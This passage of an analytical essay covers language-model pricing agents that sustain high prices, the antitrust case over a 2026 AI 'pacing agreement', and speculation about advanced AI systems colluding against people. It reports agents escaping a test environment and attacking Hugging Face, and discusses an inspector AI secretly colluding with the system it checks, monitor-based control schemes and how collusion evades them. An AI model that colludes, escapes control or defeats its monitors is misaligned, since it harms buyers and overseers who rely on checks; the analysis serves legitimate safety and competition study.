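Garra had more success with measures that changed what the agents earned. In one test, a program kept a running total of each firm's overcharges and deducted expected damages from its profit. The agents received only the lower profit figure, not the formula, but the average price still fell to 1.51. In another test, a third seller picked random prices around 1.47. The two original firms then charged an average of 1.33, below the 1.38 that Garra calculated for competition with such a newcomer. The newcomer had this effect without trying to undercut them, so helping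 a new seller enter may protect buyers better than warning the existing ones.

### How a company sets up its agent

In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied Bertrand competition with identical products, as in the two towns. The price in this setting should fall to about cost. Most of the ordinary learning programs they tested reached that price, but those that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds.

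Whether language models kept prices high depended on how Bichler and colleagues connected them to the market. Agents that read the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Other agents read a summary of their own past profits every 25 or 50 rounds and replied with a set of probabilities, which a program used to draw the price each round. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. A company might choose the second method just to save money, because it calls on the model less often.

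When Bichler and colleagues mixed different setups, one agent sometimes set a high price while the other learned to stay just below it. The first agent would occasionally cut its price briefly to win some sales, then raise it again. Both agents could earn more than under competition even though prices never settled. Unstable prices therefore do not necessarily protect buyers, and a test that looks only for steady prices would miss this pattern.

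An authority that inspected only the model and its instructions would also miss the cause, because what the agent can see and how often it acts matter too. But the two setups differ in several ways at once, so comparing them does not show which difference is responsible.

### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field evidence concerns older pricing software. It comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, cited by Lee and by Keppo and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, their margins rose after both had adopted such software, but not when only one had. This fits the idea that the programs learned to avoid undercutting each other, but it does not show that the stations divided customers or areas.

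In another American case, the Department of Justice objected to the way RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, used private information from competing landlords. Keppo and colleagues found that agents charge less when one cannot see the other's prices, and they see this as support for the resulting settlement. But human landlords who shared data through a common supplier are quite different from two separate agents that only watch the market.

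Keppo and colleagues say there is little public data on companies' use of language models for pricing because the practice is so recent. They mention two examples, neither of which shows collusion: Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, and Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small shop.

Real markets would also be harder to divide than the one Lin and colleagues gave their agents. With two firms and two products of equal size, there is only one natural way to split the market, and when costs differ it is obvious which firm should take which product. The six pipe makers, who were unequal in size, needed auctions, an auditor and votes. Nobody has shown that language models can solve that kind of problem by watching prices alone. They might do better if they could exchange messages, but then the firms would be much closer to explicit collusion.

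The models may also have learned about this type of market from economics textbooks. Lin and colleagues chose a version with two products partly because less has been written about it. Keppo and colleagues argue that buyers pay the same high price whether a model reaches it by reasoning or by repeating what it has read. But the difference matters for predicting what models will do, because one that follows a textbook may behave differently in a market that no textbook describes.

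The buyers in these experiments are formulas that turn prices into sales. They cannot combine their orders, ask a distant firm for a quote or sign a contract with a newcomer. No new seller enters, however high the price, except in Garra's test. The experiments therefore probably overstate how long agents could keep prices high where entry is easy, and are a better guide to markets like radiation treatment in Southwest Florida, where buyers have few ways to respond.

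## Could AI developers collude against the public, and is an agreement to slow down such a case?

AI developers also compete with one another, so they could divide a market as the pipe makers did. In September 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers allege the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. The alleged agreement differs from market division because it does not give any company its own customers, countries or products.

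The four sell their chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) to the same American households, so it is unlikely that they have divided that market. Their contracts with large businesses and governments are less visible, so a narrower agreement to divide customers such as hospitals might leave few public traces.

Developers may also specialise without colluding. One may sell mostly to programmers and another mostly to households because their models are good at different things. A useful test is whether either could start selling to the other's customers without breaking a promise to its rival.

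In an exclusive supply deal, a developer might promise a supplier, such as a cloud company, that it will rent all its computers from that company. This may hurt other cloud companies, or developers who then cannot get enough computers, but the developer still competes with its rivals. But if the cloud company also sells its own AI models, the contract could include a promise by one of them not to sell to banks, leaving those customers to the other. That promise would be market allocation whatever the contract was called, just as HBJ's promise to stay out of Georgia was market allocation even though it was part of a licence.

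### Would a division hold?

The small number of leading developers makes collusion easier. The minimum discount factor at which identical firms will keep to a market division falls from 0.75 with four firms to 0.50 with two. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto thinks that the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up.

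Rapid change makes collusion harder to sustain. Suppose rivals take three months to respond to poaching and the discount factor for that period is 0.98. If a new model might disrupt the market and end the arrangement, the firms must reduce the discount factor in proportion to that risk. A division among four firms fails once the risk exceeds about 23% per quarter, while a division between two can survive a risk of up to 49%. Growth partly offsets this, so if profits grow by 20% per quarter, four firms can tolerate a risk of about 36%.

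Private contracts make cheating harder to detect. Everyone can see the price of a chatbot subscription, but large companies negotiate their own terms and may use several developers' models at once. If a customer starts buying from a rival, the developer may notice only that the customer is using its model less. Large buyers can also tempt a developer to cheat by offering multi-year contracts.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what a cartel could charge. Customers could switch to them, so the cartel could charge extra only to the extent that its own models were better. Bringing the maker of an open-weight model into the cartel would not fully remove this limit, because the maker cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

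A lasting division of the whole market therefore seems unlikely. Dividing a small part of the market would be more plausible, such as secret government work, where few companies qualify and open-weight models may not be an option.

### The proposal to slow down

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a pacing agreement, an understanding among AI developers to slow the development of more capable models. According to the US law firm Holland & Knight, his two main reasons were that developers increasingly use AI to build better AI and that safety research is not keeping up. The proposal also followed an incident in July, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

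Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that can break into software on its own might have to pass certain tests before its developer could improve it further. The limits might also cover how much computing power companies use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI.
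3. Democratic countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, with inspections to check that everyone complied.

The second step requires competitors to agree among themselves. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, Amodei wrote that the government need not take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The waiver's scope is unclear. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, understood the request to cover talks about jointly limiting the pace of development, which go well beyond warning each other of dangers. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, called "broad".

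Three rival leaders supported Amodei on the day the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and also promised to admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed as well. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he did not expect research itself to slow. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

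A voluntary slowdown may be harder to sustain than a division of customers, because a company that cheats may keep its lead. Suppose each developer earns 100 per quarter while all hold back, and one can earn 150 for a quarter by secretly racing ahead. If the others then catch up and everyone earns 80 per quarter from then on, the critical discount factor is 50/(50 + 20), or 0.71. But if the cheat's head start lets it keep earning 110, the threat of a renewed race will not deter it, however patient it is.

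This makes it important to detect cheating early. The evaluators would play a role like that of the pipe makers' auditor, who checked the members' shipments. Amodei doubts that voluntary commitments are enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that a single company that abandons them can endanger the public.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

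The four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after the essay. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They ask for three times their losses and a court order against the agreement.

The plaintiffs call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' replies as the acceptance, and two later statements from OpenAI as the confirmation. On 14 September, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

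The plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to July. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, senior staff at several leading developers signed a statement that month about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. However, that statement asked governments to support a global slowdown, and the plaintiffs do not object to asking for regulation. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they do not even object to companies asking for an antitrust exemption. They also accept that each company may slow down on its own, but complain that the four decided to do so together.

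It may be hardest to prove that the four agreed on anything definite. A proposal to collude becomes a conspiracy only if somebody accepts it, as the crack-sealing case shows. "Dario is right" could be acceptance or just an opinion, and a company whose owner expects research to continue at the same speed has not obviously promised to slow it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Lehane's statement is better evidence because it describes work the companies were doing together. But that work may have been joint testing or sharing information about attacks, which antitrust officials generally regard as lawful.

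The plaintiffs must also show that an agreement, rather than each company's own decisions, made products worse. OpenAI had paused some of its training after the July incident, well before the essay. Anthropic later postponed training its next model from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It might have done this anyway, or it might have felt able to wait because it expected its rivals to wait too.

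Subscribers say that slower progress reduces the value of what they pay for. That loss, like other lost innovation, is hard to measure. Suppose a better model, worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber, arrives two months late. Each subscriber loses $10, so ten million lose $100 million, which the court would triple to $300 million in damages. If the delay were two weeks, or the new model were hardly better, the loss could be close to zero. Most of any harm from the September statements had not yet happened when the plaintiffs sued, so their request for a court order may be stronger than their claim for damages.

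None of the four companies immediately commented on the lawsuit. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, a private alternative to a trial. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs opposed this in October. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge refused to let SpaceXAI split off. That decision does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether any such agreement was illegal.

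AI developers also face the opposite complaint. In November, four nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court for endangering the public, and asked a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* describes the case, which rests on California's unfair competition law.

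### Why safety is a difficult defence

US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and plain agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning they condemn them without examining the effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court might treat an agreement to slow AI development as a plain limit on output, in which case even a compelling safety argument would probably not make it legal.

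The rule of reason might not help much either, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and unsafe buildings. Without deciding whether this was true, the Supreme Court held that Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

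AI developers who say that racing endangers everyone make a similar argument. The subscribers reply, echoing the Court's reasoning, that antitrust law does "not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Court objected to private competitors making this decision at all, so its objection would still apply if the developers answered, as they might, that an AI disaster could be far worse than a collapsed bridge.

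The ruling does not prevent all cooperation on safety. The Court accepted that professional rules may regulate and promote competition. A common safety test, for example, might help buyers who cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, because developers could then compete for a better score. Holland & Knight distinguishes companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own schedules from companies that collectively slow their progress. The first arrangement has a much better chance in court. Congress could also order a slowdown, and companies that obeyed would not need an agreement with one another.

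### Exemption, guidance or neither

Amodei argues for a waiver on the grounds that competition punishes careful developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race to the bottom makes serious harm more likely. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race, and he does not want Amodei or the industry to set the pace.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, suspects that the companies want protection from competitors. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Regulation would make entry more expensive, and the exemption would let the companies already in the market cooperate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

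Other current and former officials think existing law leaves enough room for safety work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, said that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws can deal with dangerous and untested products.

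Woodward referred to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the two antitrust agencies said companies could generally share technical information about attacks. Under that statement, a developer could probably warn rivals that a certain trick bypasses models' safeguards. The statement does not cover an agreement to train smaller models or release them later. Officials who say no exemption is needed and developers who ask for one may therefore have different kinds of cooperation in mind.

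The Justice Department can also review a planned collaboration and say whether it intends to challenge the plan. This gives companies less protection than an exemption would. Courts may find an agency's guidance persuasive, but it doesn't bind them or private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a group of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common view was that Congress should not create an exemption but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that limit competition. Another feared that if regulators accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would soon have to accept other social goals, and doubted that *Professional Engineers* allows this. At least one was open to an exemption,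 fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated without clear limits.

### Slower products instead of divided buyers

A pacing agreement restrains innovation, and perhaps output, but does not allocate the market. Buyers can still choose among all the developers, who still compete on price. Suppose the two firms in the two-town example both sell everywhere at 20, and each has a new version that is worth 10 more to every buyer and costs no more to make. At a price of 20, buyers in each town would buy 90 units and have a surplus of 4,050, compared with 3,200 now. If the firms agree to hold the new version back for one period, buyers in each town lose 850. If the firms divided the towns instead, buyers in each town would lose 2,400 every period.

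| | Market allocation | Pacing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers a buyer can choose from | One | All of them |
| What the rivals stop competing on | Price, quality and service | How fast their products improve |
| Who pays | Buyers in each territory | Buyers who wait for better products, and newcomers if the terms keep them out |
| Who gains | The firms | Anyone the delay makes safer, and firms that save on research or protect a lead |

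Suppose the new version also has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost each town 10,000, an expected loss of 1,000. If the firms use the delay to reduce the chance to 1%, they save each town an expected 900, slightly more than its buyers lose by waiting. If they reduce it only to 5%, they save 500, and the delay is not worth it. If they do no safety work, the delay only postpones the risk.

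The buyers bear the whole cost of 850, while an accident could hurt anyone in the town. Subscribers can therefore lose from an agreement that benefits the public as a whole, and a court that considers only competition among the sellers would count that loss but not the risk of an accident. A market-allocation cartel has no comparable benefit to offset its buyers' losses.

The firms may still gain from a delay that protects nobody. They save the cost of research they would otherwise need to keep up with each other, and the leader is less likely to lose its place. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that pacing will favour large companies over newcomers and open-source models. Countries may be shut out too. *China Daily*, a state newspaper quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, compared the plan to a club that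 writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list.

### Telling protection from self-interest

Several features would make a pacing agreement more likely to protect the public than the companies:

- It limits a specific danger, such as a model's ability to attack computer systems, and the limit ends when a developer passes a published test.
- The companies do not discuss prices, customers or wages, and remain free to compete on anything the safety limit does not cover.
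- A public authority approves the terms and can change or cancel them.
- The people who check compliance do not depend on the companies for their income.
- A newcomer can afford to comply, and the rules do not apply to models too weak to be dangerous.
- The companies can show that they used the extra time to reduce the danger.

A company's willingness to give up revenue is also encouraging, but it is weaker evidence because cartel members give up sales too, hoping to earn more later.

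On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, which proposed five principles for legislation. He would require companies to assess risks before training models or using them internally, give evaluators access, and submit to tests by government agencies or licensed outside organizations. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. The government could block a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Such laws may have better prospects in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

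A law along these lines would give the public more say than a private agreement and would largely avoid the problem in *Professional Engineers*. Some people think it still wouldn't protect the public enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days on its own. This is consistent with Amodei's argument that a company cannot realistically wait much longer unless its rivals wait too, but also with the suspicion that Anthropic wants the law to slow its rivals down.

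Ferguson's concern about a moat would also remain. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator, which few newcomers could afford. If the law required anything similar, legislators would have to exempt smaller developers or pay the evaluators another way, such as through a levy on the largest companies.

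## Could advanced AI systems divide resources among themselves at people's expense?

People run the companies that develop AI, so customers can sue those companies and legislators can regulate them. A more speculative worry is that future AI systems might have aims of their own and bargain with each other, leaving people in the position of the buyers in the two towns. Nobody has seen such a bargain. Arguments about it draw on game theory, comparisons with firms and states, and experiments with far simpler systems.

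### Rivals as guards

People who are less worried often expect AI systems to keep each other in check. *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, an essay about the danger, lists this as a common objection. The argument is that if many companies and governments have powerful AI, none of them can bring down civilisation alone. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, takes a similar view in its book *Gaming the Future*. According to a blog post responding to the book, *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), the institute expects a variety of AI systems to recreate the checks and balances of the US constitution.

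*A Dark Forest of ASIs* describes how the risk of attack might restrain superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than any person. A superintelligence that tried to dominate the others would risk being attacked and destroyed, so each might instead stay inconspicuous and do without most of the resources it could use. People would benefit from this restraint even if none of the systems cared about them.

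The argument that AI systems would keep one another in check works best against a single system that wants everything. The others have less reason to resist a deal that gives each of them a share. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* warns that AI systems might check and balance each other and still act like an unchecked government towards people. The Dutch and English East India Companies did something similar in 1619, when they set up a joint council with four members from each company and none from the Banda Islands.

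### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

The best-known version of this objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that the 20 cooperate with each other but not with people. An equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

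Yudkowsky also doubts that people could use one AI system to check another. Suppose one system designs machines and has a hidden goal of filling the universe with staples, while a second inspects the designs and has a hidden goal of filling it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets its designs through. If the inspector can verify that commitment, both systems gain by dividing the universe between them, as cartel members divide a market, and the people who relied on the inspection lose.

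The two systems can bargain because their goals are different but not opposed. Each would rather have half the world's metal than let people switch them both off. If every gain for one were an equal loss for the other, they would have nothing to bargain about. Yudkowsky accepts this exception but doubts that developers could build such a pair.

It is less obvious why people would be the ones left out. When three parties compete, any two can combine against the third, so an AI system might side with people against its rival. Yudkowsky answers that people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, and so cannot take part in a deal that depends on such reasoning. This would make people less attractive partners, but it does not show that no AI system would ever choose them. People often make deals with others whose minds they cannot read, using deposits, contracts and exchanges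 in small steps.

AI systems might also fail to agree on shares, as states do when each side hides its weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, point out that greater intelligence does not necessarily solve this problem. Fearon's model of war, with the same prize of 100 and loss of 20 each, gives an example:

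1. One system thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival is equally strong and a 30% chance that the rival is much stronger, with an 80% chance of winning a fight.
2. If it asks for 40, even the stronger rival accepts, because the remaining 60 is as much as that rival expects from fighting.
3. If it asks for 70, an equal rival accepts the remaining 30, but a stronger one fights. The first system then expects 20 − 20 = 0.
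4. Asking for 70 is worth 0.7 × 70 = 49 on average, which is better than a certain 40. The system therefore takes the risk, and 30% of the time the two fight.

Language models have sometimes failed at easier problems than maintaining a division of resources. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which groups of models had to share resources such as the fish in a lake. Even the best models took so much that the resource survived in only 54% of cases. Current models may well do better, but any coalition would have to solve this kind of problem to maintain such a division.

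### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, rejects the idea that people would face a united group of AI systems. He made this argument in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* and restated it in 2022. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts the argument. He assumes that any single system might lie, and asks how people could still get trustworthy answers from several of them.

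In his arrangement, some systems propose answers or plans, and others, with different training and opposing tasks, look for faults. People use this criticism to choose among the proposals. Specialised systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps while others monitor the work and report to people. A deceptive proposal succeeds only if every critic that notices the deception keeps quiet.

Drexler lists conditions that make this kind of collusion easier or harder:

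| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The others can carry on | The whole scheme fails |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

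He argues that good engineers would often choose the conditions in the last column anyway. Several independent proposals are more likely to include a good one, and a critic is more useful if it gains nothing from the proposal it reviews. He claims only that people can build some arrangements that resist collusion, so an example of AI systems colluding would not refute him.

Yudkowsky disagreed, saying it takes a certain hubris to expect 20 much more intelligent systems to defect when all of them would do better by cooperating. He accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what people could do with those before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler answered that people could use them to plan and build defences that would limit the damage later systems could do.

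Drexler and Yudkowsky are partly discussing different situations. Drexler describes systems whose designer controls what each one sees and remembers, while Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences act freely in the world. Drexler's argument is convincing for the first situation, at least until the systems become good enough to escape their designer's control. But companies also want agents that remember earlier work and communicate over the internet, and a careless developer could build those instead. Drexler warns that people may deploy AI incompetently or maliciously, so he also wants strong defences.

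### How many minds?

For n identical firms that divide a market, the critical discount factor, which is the minimum weight they must place on future profits for collusion to last, is 1 − 1/n. It rises from 0.50 with two members to 0.95 with 20. If AI systems behave like firms, a large group of them should therefore find collusion harder than a small one. But AI systems are hard to count. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each with one to three top models running in a million copies. He concluded that about ten minds would decide almost everything.

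Suppose each of 1,000 systems has a 1% chance of reporting a plot against people. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 99.996%, by the same calculation as for Stigler's secret discounts. That chance falls to 1% if the systems are copies that always decide alike. The chance of a report therefore depends on the number of independent decisions, which may be much smaller than the number of running programs.

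The effect of a single report also depends on what the systems are doing. One honest critic can expose a false answer, just as one honest bid can spoil a rigged auction. But if 19 of 20 systems can hold a power station by themselves, losing the twentieth changes little. If a few models dominated, AI systems would probably find collusion easier than firms do, although this is only a forecast.

### Reading each other's promises

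A firm cannot directly check whether a rival intends to keep a promise, so it has to wait and watch sales. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems might be able to make promises that others can verify, because they are made of code.

In a simple theoretical case, each firm in the two towns leaves its decisions to a program that can read the other firm's program. Both programs follow the same rule, which is to sell only in the home town at 60 if the other program is an exact copy, and otherwise to sell in both towns at 20. Two such programs divide the towns. If one firm changes its program to sell in the other's town, the programs no longer match, so the other program sells at 20 in both towns and the firm that made the change earns nothing. The division holds even if the firms compete only once, so it does not depend on how patient they are.

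Real systems would have much more trouble. Each would need access to the other's code, proof that this was the code running, and the ability to predict what it would do. Developers usually keep their best models secret from competitors, and they can retrain a model after it has made a promise. Yudkowsky describes a language model's thoughts as hidden behind a "giant wall of floating-point numbers". He expects superintelligences to overcome this, and if he is right, they would find collusion much easier than firms do. But according to Hammond and colleagues, most results on such commitments are still theoretical.

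### Thinking alike

Two copies of the same model may not need to verify anything to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe a line of reasoning, sometimes called superrationality, in which an agent expects a similar agent to make the same choice it does, and so compares the outcome if both cooperate with the outcome if both defect.

Suppose the firms in the two towns meet only once. As before, each earns 1,600 if both stay at home, a lone invader earns 3,200, and neither earns anything if both invade. Let p be the chance that the rival makes the same choice. An agent that reasons in this way expects 1,600 × p from staying at home and 3,200 × (1 − p) from invading. Staying at home looks better if p is more than two thirds.

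Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one firm's choice does not cause the other's, and entering the rival's market earns at least as much as staying out, whatever the rival does. But two copies of a model may act on it even if it is mistaken. Managers of rival firms are seldom similar enough to rely on it, so similarity probably makes collusion easier for AI systems, though how future systems will reason is conjecture.

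Similar systems may also have the same goal, and so no conflict to settle. Hammond and colleagues count unwanted cooperation between such systems as collusion too. But these systems resemble a merged company more than a cartel, so people would find it harder to turn them against each other.

Developers could reduce this danger by using different models to check each other, but models from different companies may still make the same decisions. In the pricing experiments, mixing language models from different companies did not generally reduce collusion.

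### Patience and repeated dealings

An AI system with goals for the distant future might be more patient than any company, because it does not age or have shareholders who expect quarterly results. But its developer may replace it within months. Suppose a system has a discount factor of 0.99 per month and a one in six chance of being replaced each month. Its effective discount factor is 0.99 × 5/6 = 0.825, which is enough to sustain a division among five identical members but not among six.

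Replacement matters less if the system cares about what happens after it is gone. It may then help a successor with the same goals. Nobody knows whether advanced systems will have goals of this kind. In some of the pricing experiments, researchers wrote a discount factor into the instructions, so those experiments don't show how patient a system with its own aims would be. It is therefore unclear whether patience would make collusion easier for AI systems than for firms.

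Collusion between AI systems is easier for people to prevent when it depends on repeated dealings. Drexler suggests using a fixed model that starts each task with no memory of the last one. Such a model cannot reward or punish another system for past behavior, so ordinary cartel theory predicts that it will not collude. The prediction fails if the systems can read each other's code, or if they are copies that expect each other to make the same choice, because either would let them collude even in a single meeting. Under Drexler's conditions, AI systems would probably collude less easily than firms, which always remember their rivals.

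If people lost control and AI systems divided everything among themselves, a stronger system might then seize a weaker one's share, as Germany seized the Soviet part of Poland. Unlike firms, states also face this risk. A weak system that foresees such a seizure has a reason to prefer that people keep some power. Promises that the systems could verify might solve the problem, which is another reason such promises matter so much.

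### Punishment and newcomers

Firms in a cartel punish a defector with a price war, which costs them money too. AI systems might be able to destroy a defector or cut off its computing power. The threat that is supposed to stop one superintelligence from dominating the others could therefore also stop a member from leaving a coalition. The argument that superintelligences would keep each other in check assumes that they would use their power only against a system that takes too much.

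On the other hand, an AI system may be hard to identify. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that developers can copy, alter or restart an agent at almost no cost. They see this mainly as a problem for authorities, because a developer could make a small change to a penalized model and present it as a new one. A coalition of AI systems would have the same problem punishing a member that came back in a different form. There is no evidence yet on which of these effects is stronger, so it is unclear whether AI systems could punish each other more easily than firms can.

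Newcomers can upset an existing arrangement. Idowu and colleagues cite three French mobile operators that avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched budget brands of their own. Idowu and colleagues suggest that platforms where AI agents trade could likewise keep adding new agents and moving existing ones between groups.

As long as people control the training of new models, they can create new competitors more easily than a government can create a telephone company. This should make collusion harder for AI systems than for firms. But a new competitor needs chips and electricity, and a coalition that controlled those could keep it out. The coalition could also let it join, which would make collusion only slightly harder to sustain, since going from 20 identical members to 21 raises the critical discount factor from 0.950 to 0.952.

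### What the Hugging Face incident can tell us

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, many AI agents joined an action that nobody had authorised. This counts against the idea that large numbers alone prevent AI systems from acting together. However, it is weak evidence about how rival systems would behave, because the agents ran largely on one developer's model, which made them more like branches of one company than members of a cartel.

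Cartel members are tempted to cheat each other because their interests conflict, but AI agents that share a model and a task may have no such conflict. Their common training may also lead them to respond the same way to the same situation without any agreement.

A better test would use models from several developers and give them conflicting goals. Any agent could report the others for a reward, and researchers could raise the reward until an agent accepted it. They could also compare mixed groups with groups of copies of a single model. The pricing experiments did mix models, but no seller could report another. Hammond and colleagues found that most research on AI collusion was either speculative or limited to simple settings.

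### Who rewards the defector?

When the northern firm starts selling in the south, it gains 1,600 because southern buyers prefer its lower price. The buyers do not need to know about the cartel or organise anything. An AI coalition that simply took resources would have no buyers, so a member that left would gain only what people could give it or had the power to withhold.

Suppose a member gets 10 per period while it stays in the coalition. If it leaves, people pay it a single reward in place of that period's 10, and it gets 4 in every later period because the others shut it out. It gives up 10 now and 6 per period afterwards, so leaving pays if

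reward > 10 + 6 × δ/(1 − δ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for defecting must exceed 10 + 54 = 64, and at 0.99 it must exceed 10 + 594 = 604. Idowu and colleagues likewise warn that a single reward for defecting may not be enough when agents expect to deal with each other for a long time.

The necessary reward changes a great deal with what the member expects to happen:

| What the member expects after leaving | Reward needed at 0.9 | Reward needed at 0.99 |
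|---|---|---|
| 4 per period | 64 | 604 |
| Nothing, because the others destroy it | 100 | 1,000 |
| 8 per period, because people protect it | 28 | 208 |
| 4 per period, in a coalition with a 10% chance of collapsing each period anyway | 36 | 59 |
| 4 per period, plus 5 because it values people's welfare | 19 | 109 |

In the fourth row, the member would also get 4 per period if it stayed and the coalition collapsed. Doubt about the coalition's future therefore reduces the reward for a very patient member from 604 to 59. A system that cares somewhat about people is also much easier to win over, so even partly successful efforts to give AI systems good aims could help divide them.

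A guaranteed income can work better than a single payment. If people promise the member 10 per period after it leaves, a reward of just over 10 is enough, however patient the member is. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Banerjee (2023) for pricing programs. The first program to cut its price would have its revenue topped up, but only if the others retaliated by cutting theirs. If the promise is credible, the programs go back to competing and nobody has to pay. A very generous reward might lead agents to start plots in order to report them.

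An AI system that exposes the others also has to trust people to give it the promised reward, because they might decide to switch it off as well. If it sees only a 50% chance that they will keep their word, the reward has to double from 604 to 1,208. Leniency programmes have the same problem, but a company can go to court if the authorities break a promise of immunity. AI systems might need a legal right to hold property or enforce contracts before they could rely on such an offer.

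For now, people have a lot to offer AI systems or withhold from them. They run the power stations, chip factories and data centres, and they can retrain a model or switch it off. A comment on *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that people are unlikely to keep anything of economic value once AI can do nearly every task more efficiently. The main exception it discusses is work that customers value because a person does it. On this view, people would have nothing left to trade and would survive only through the benevolence of AI systems.

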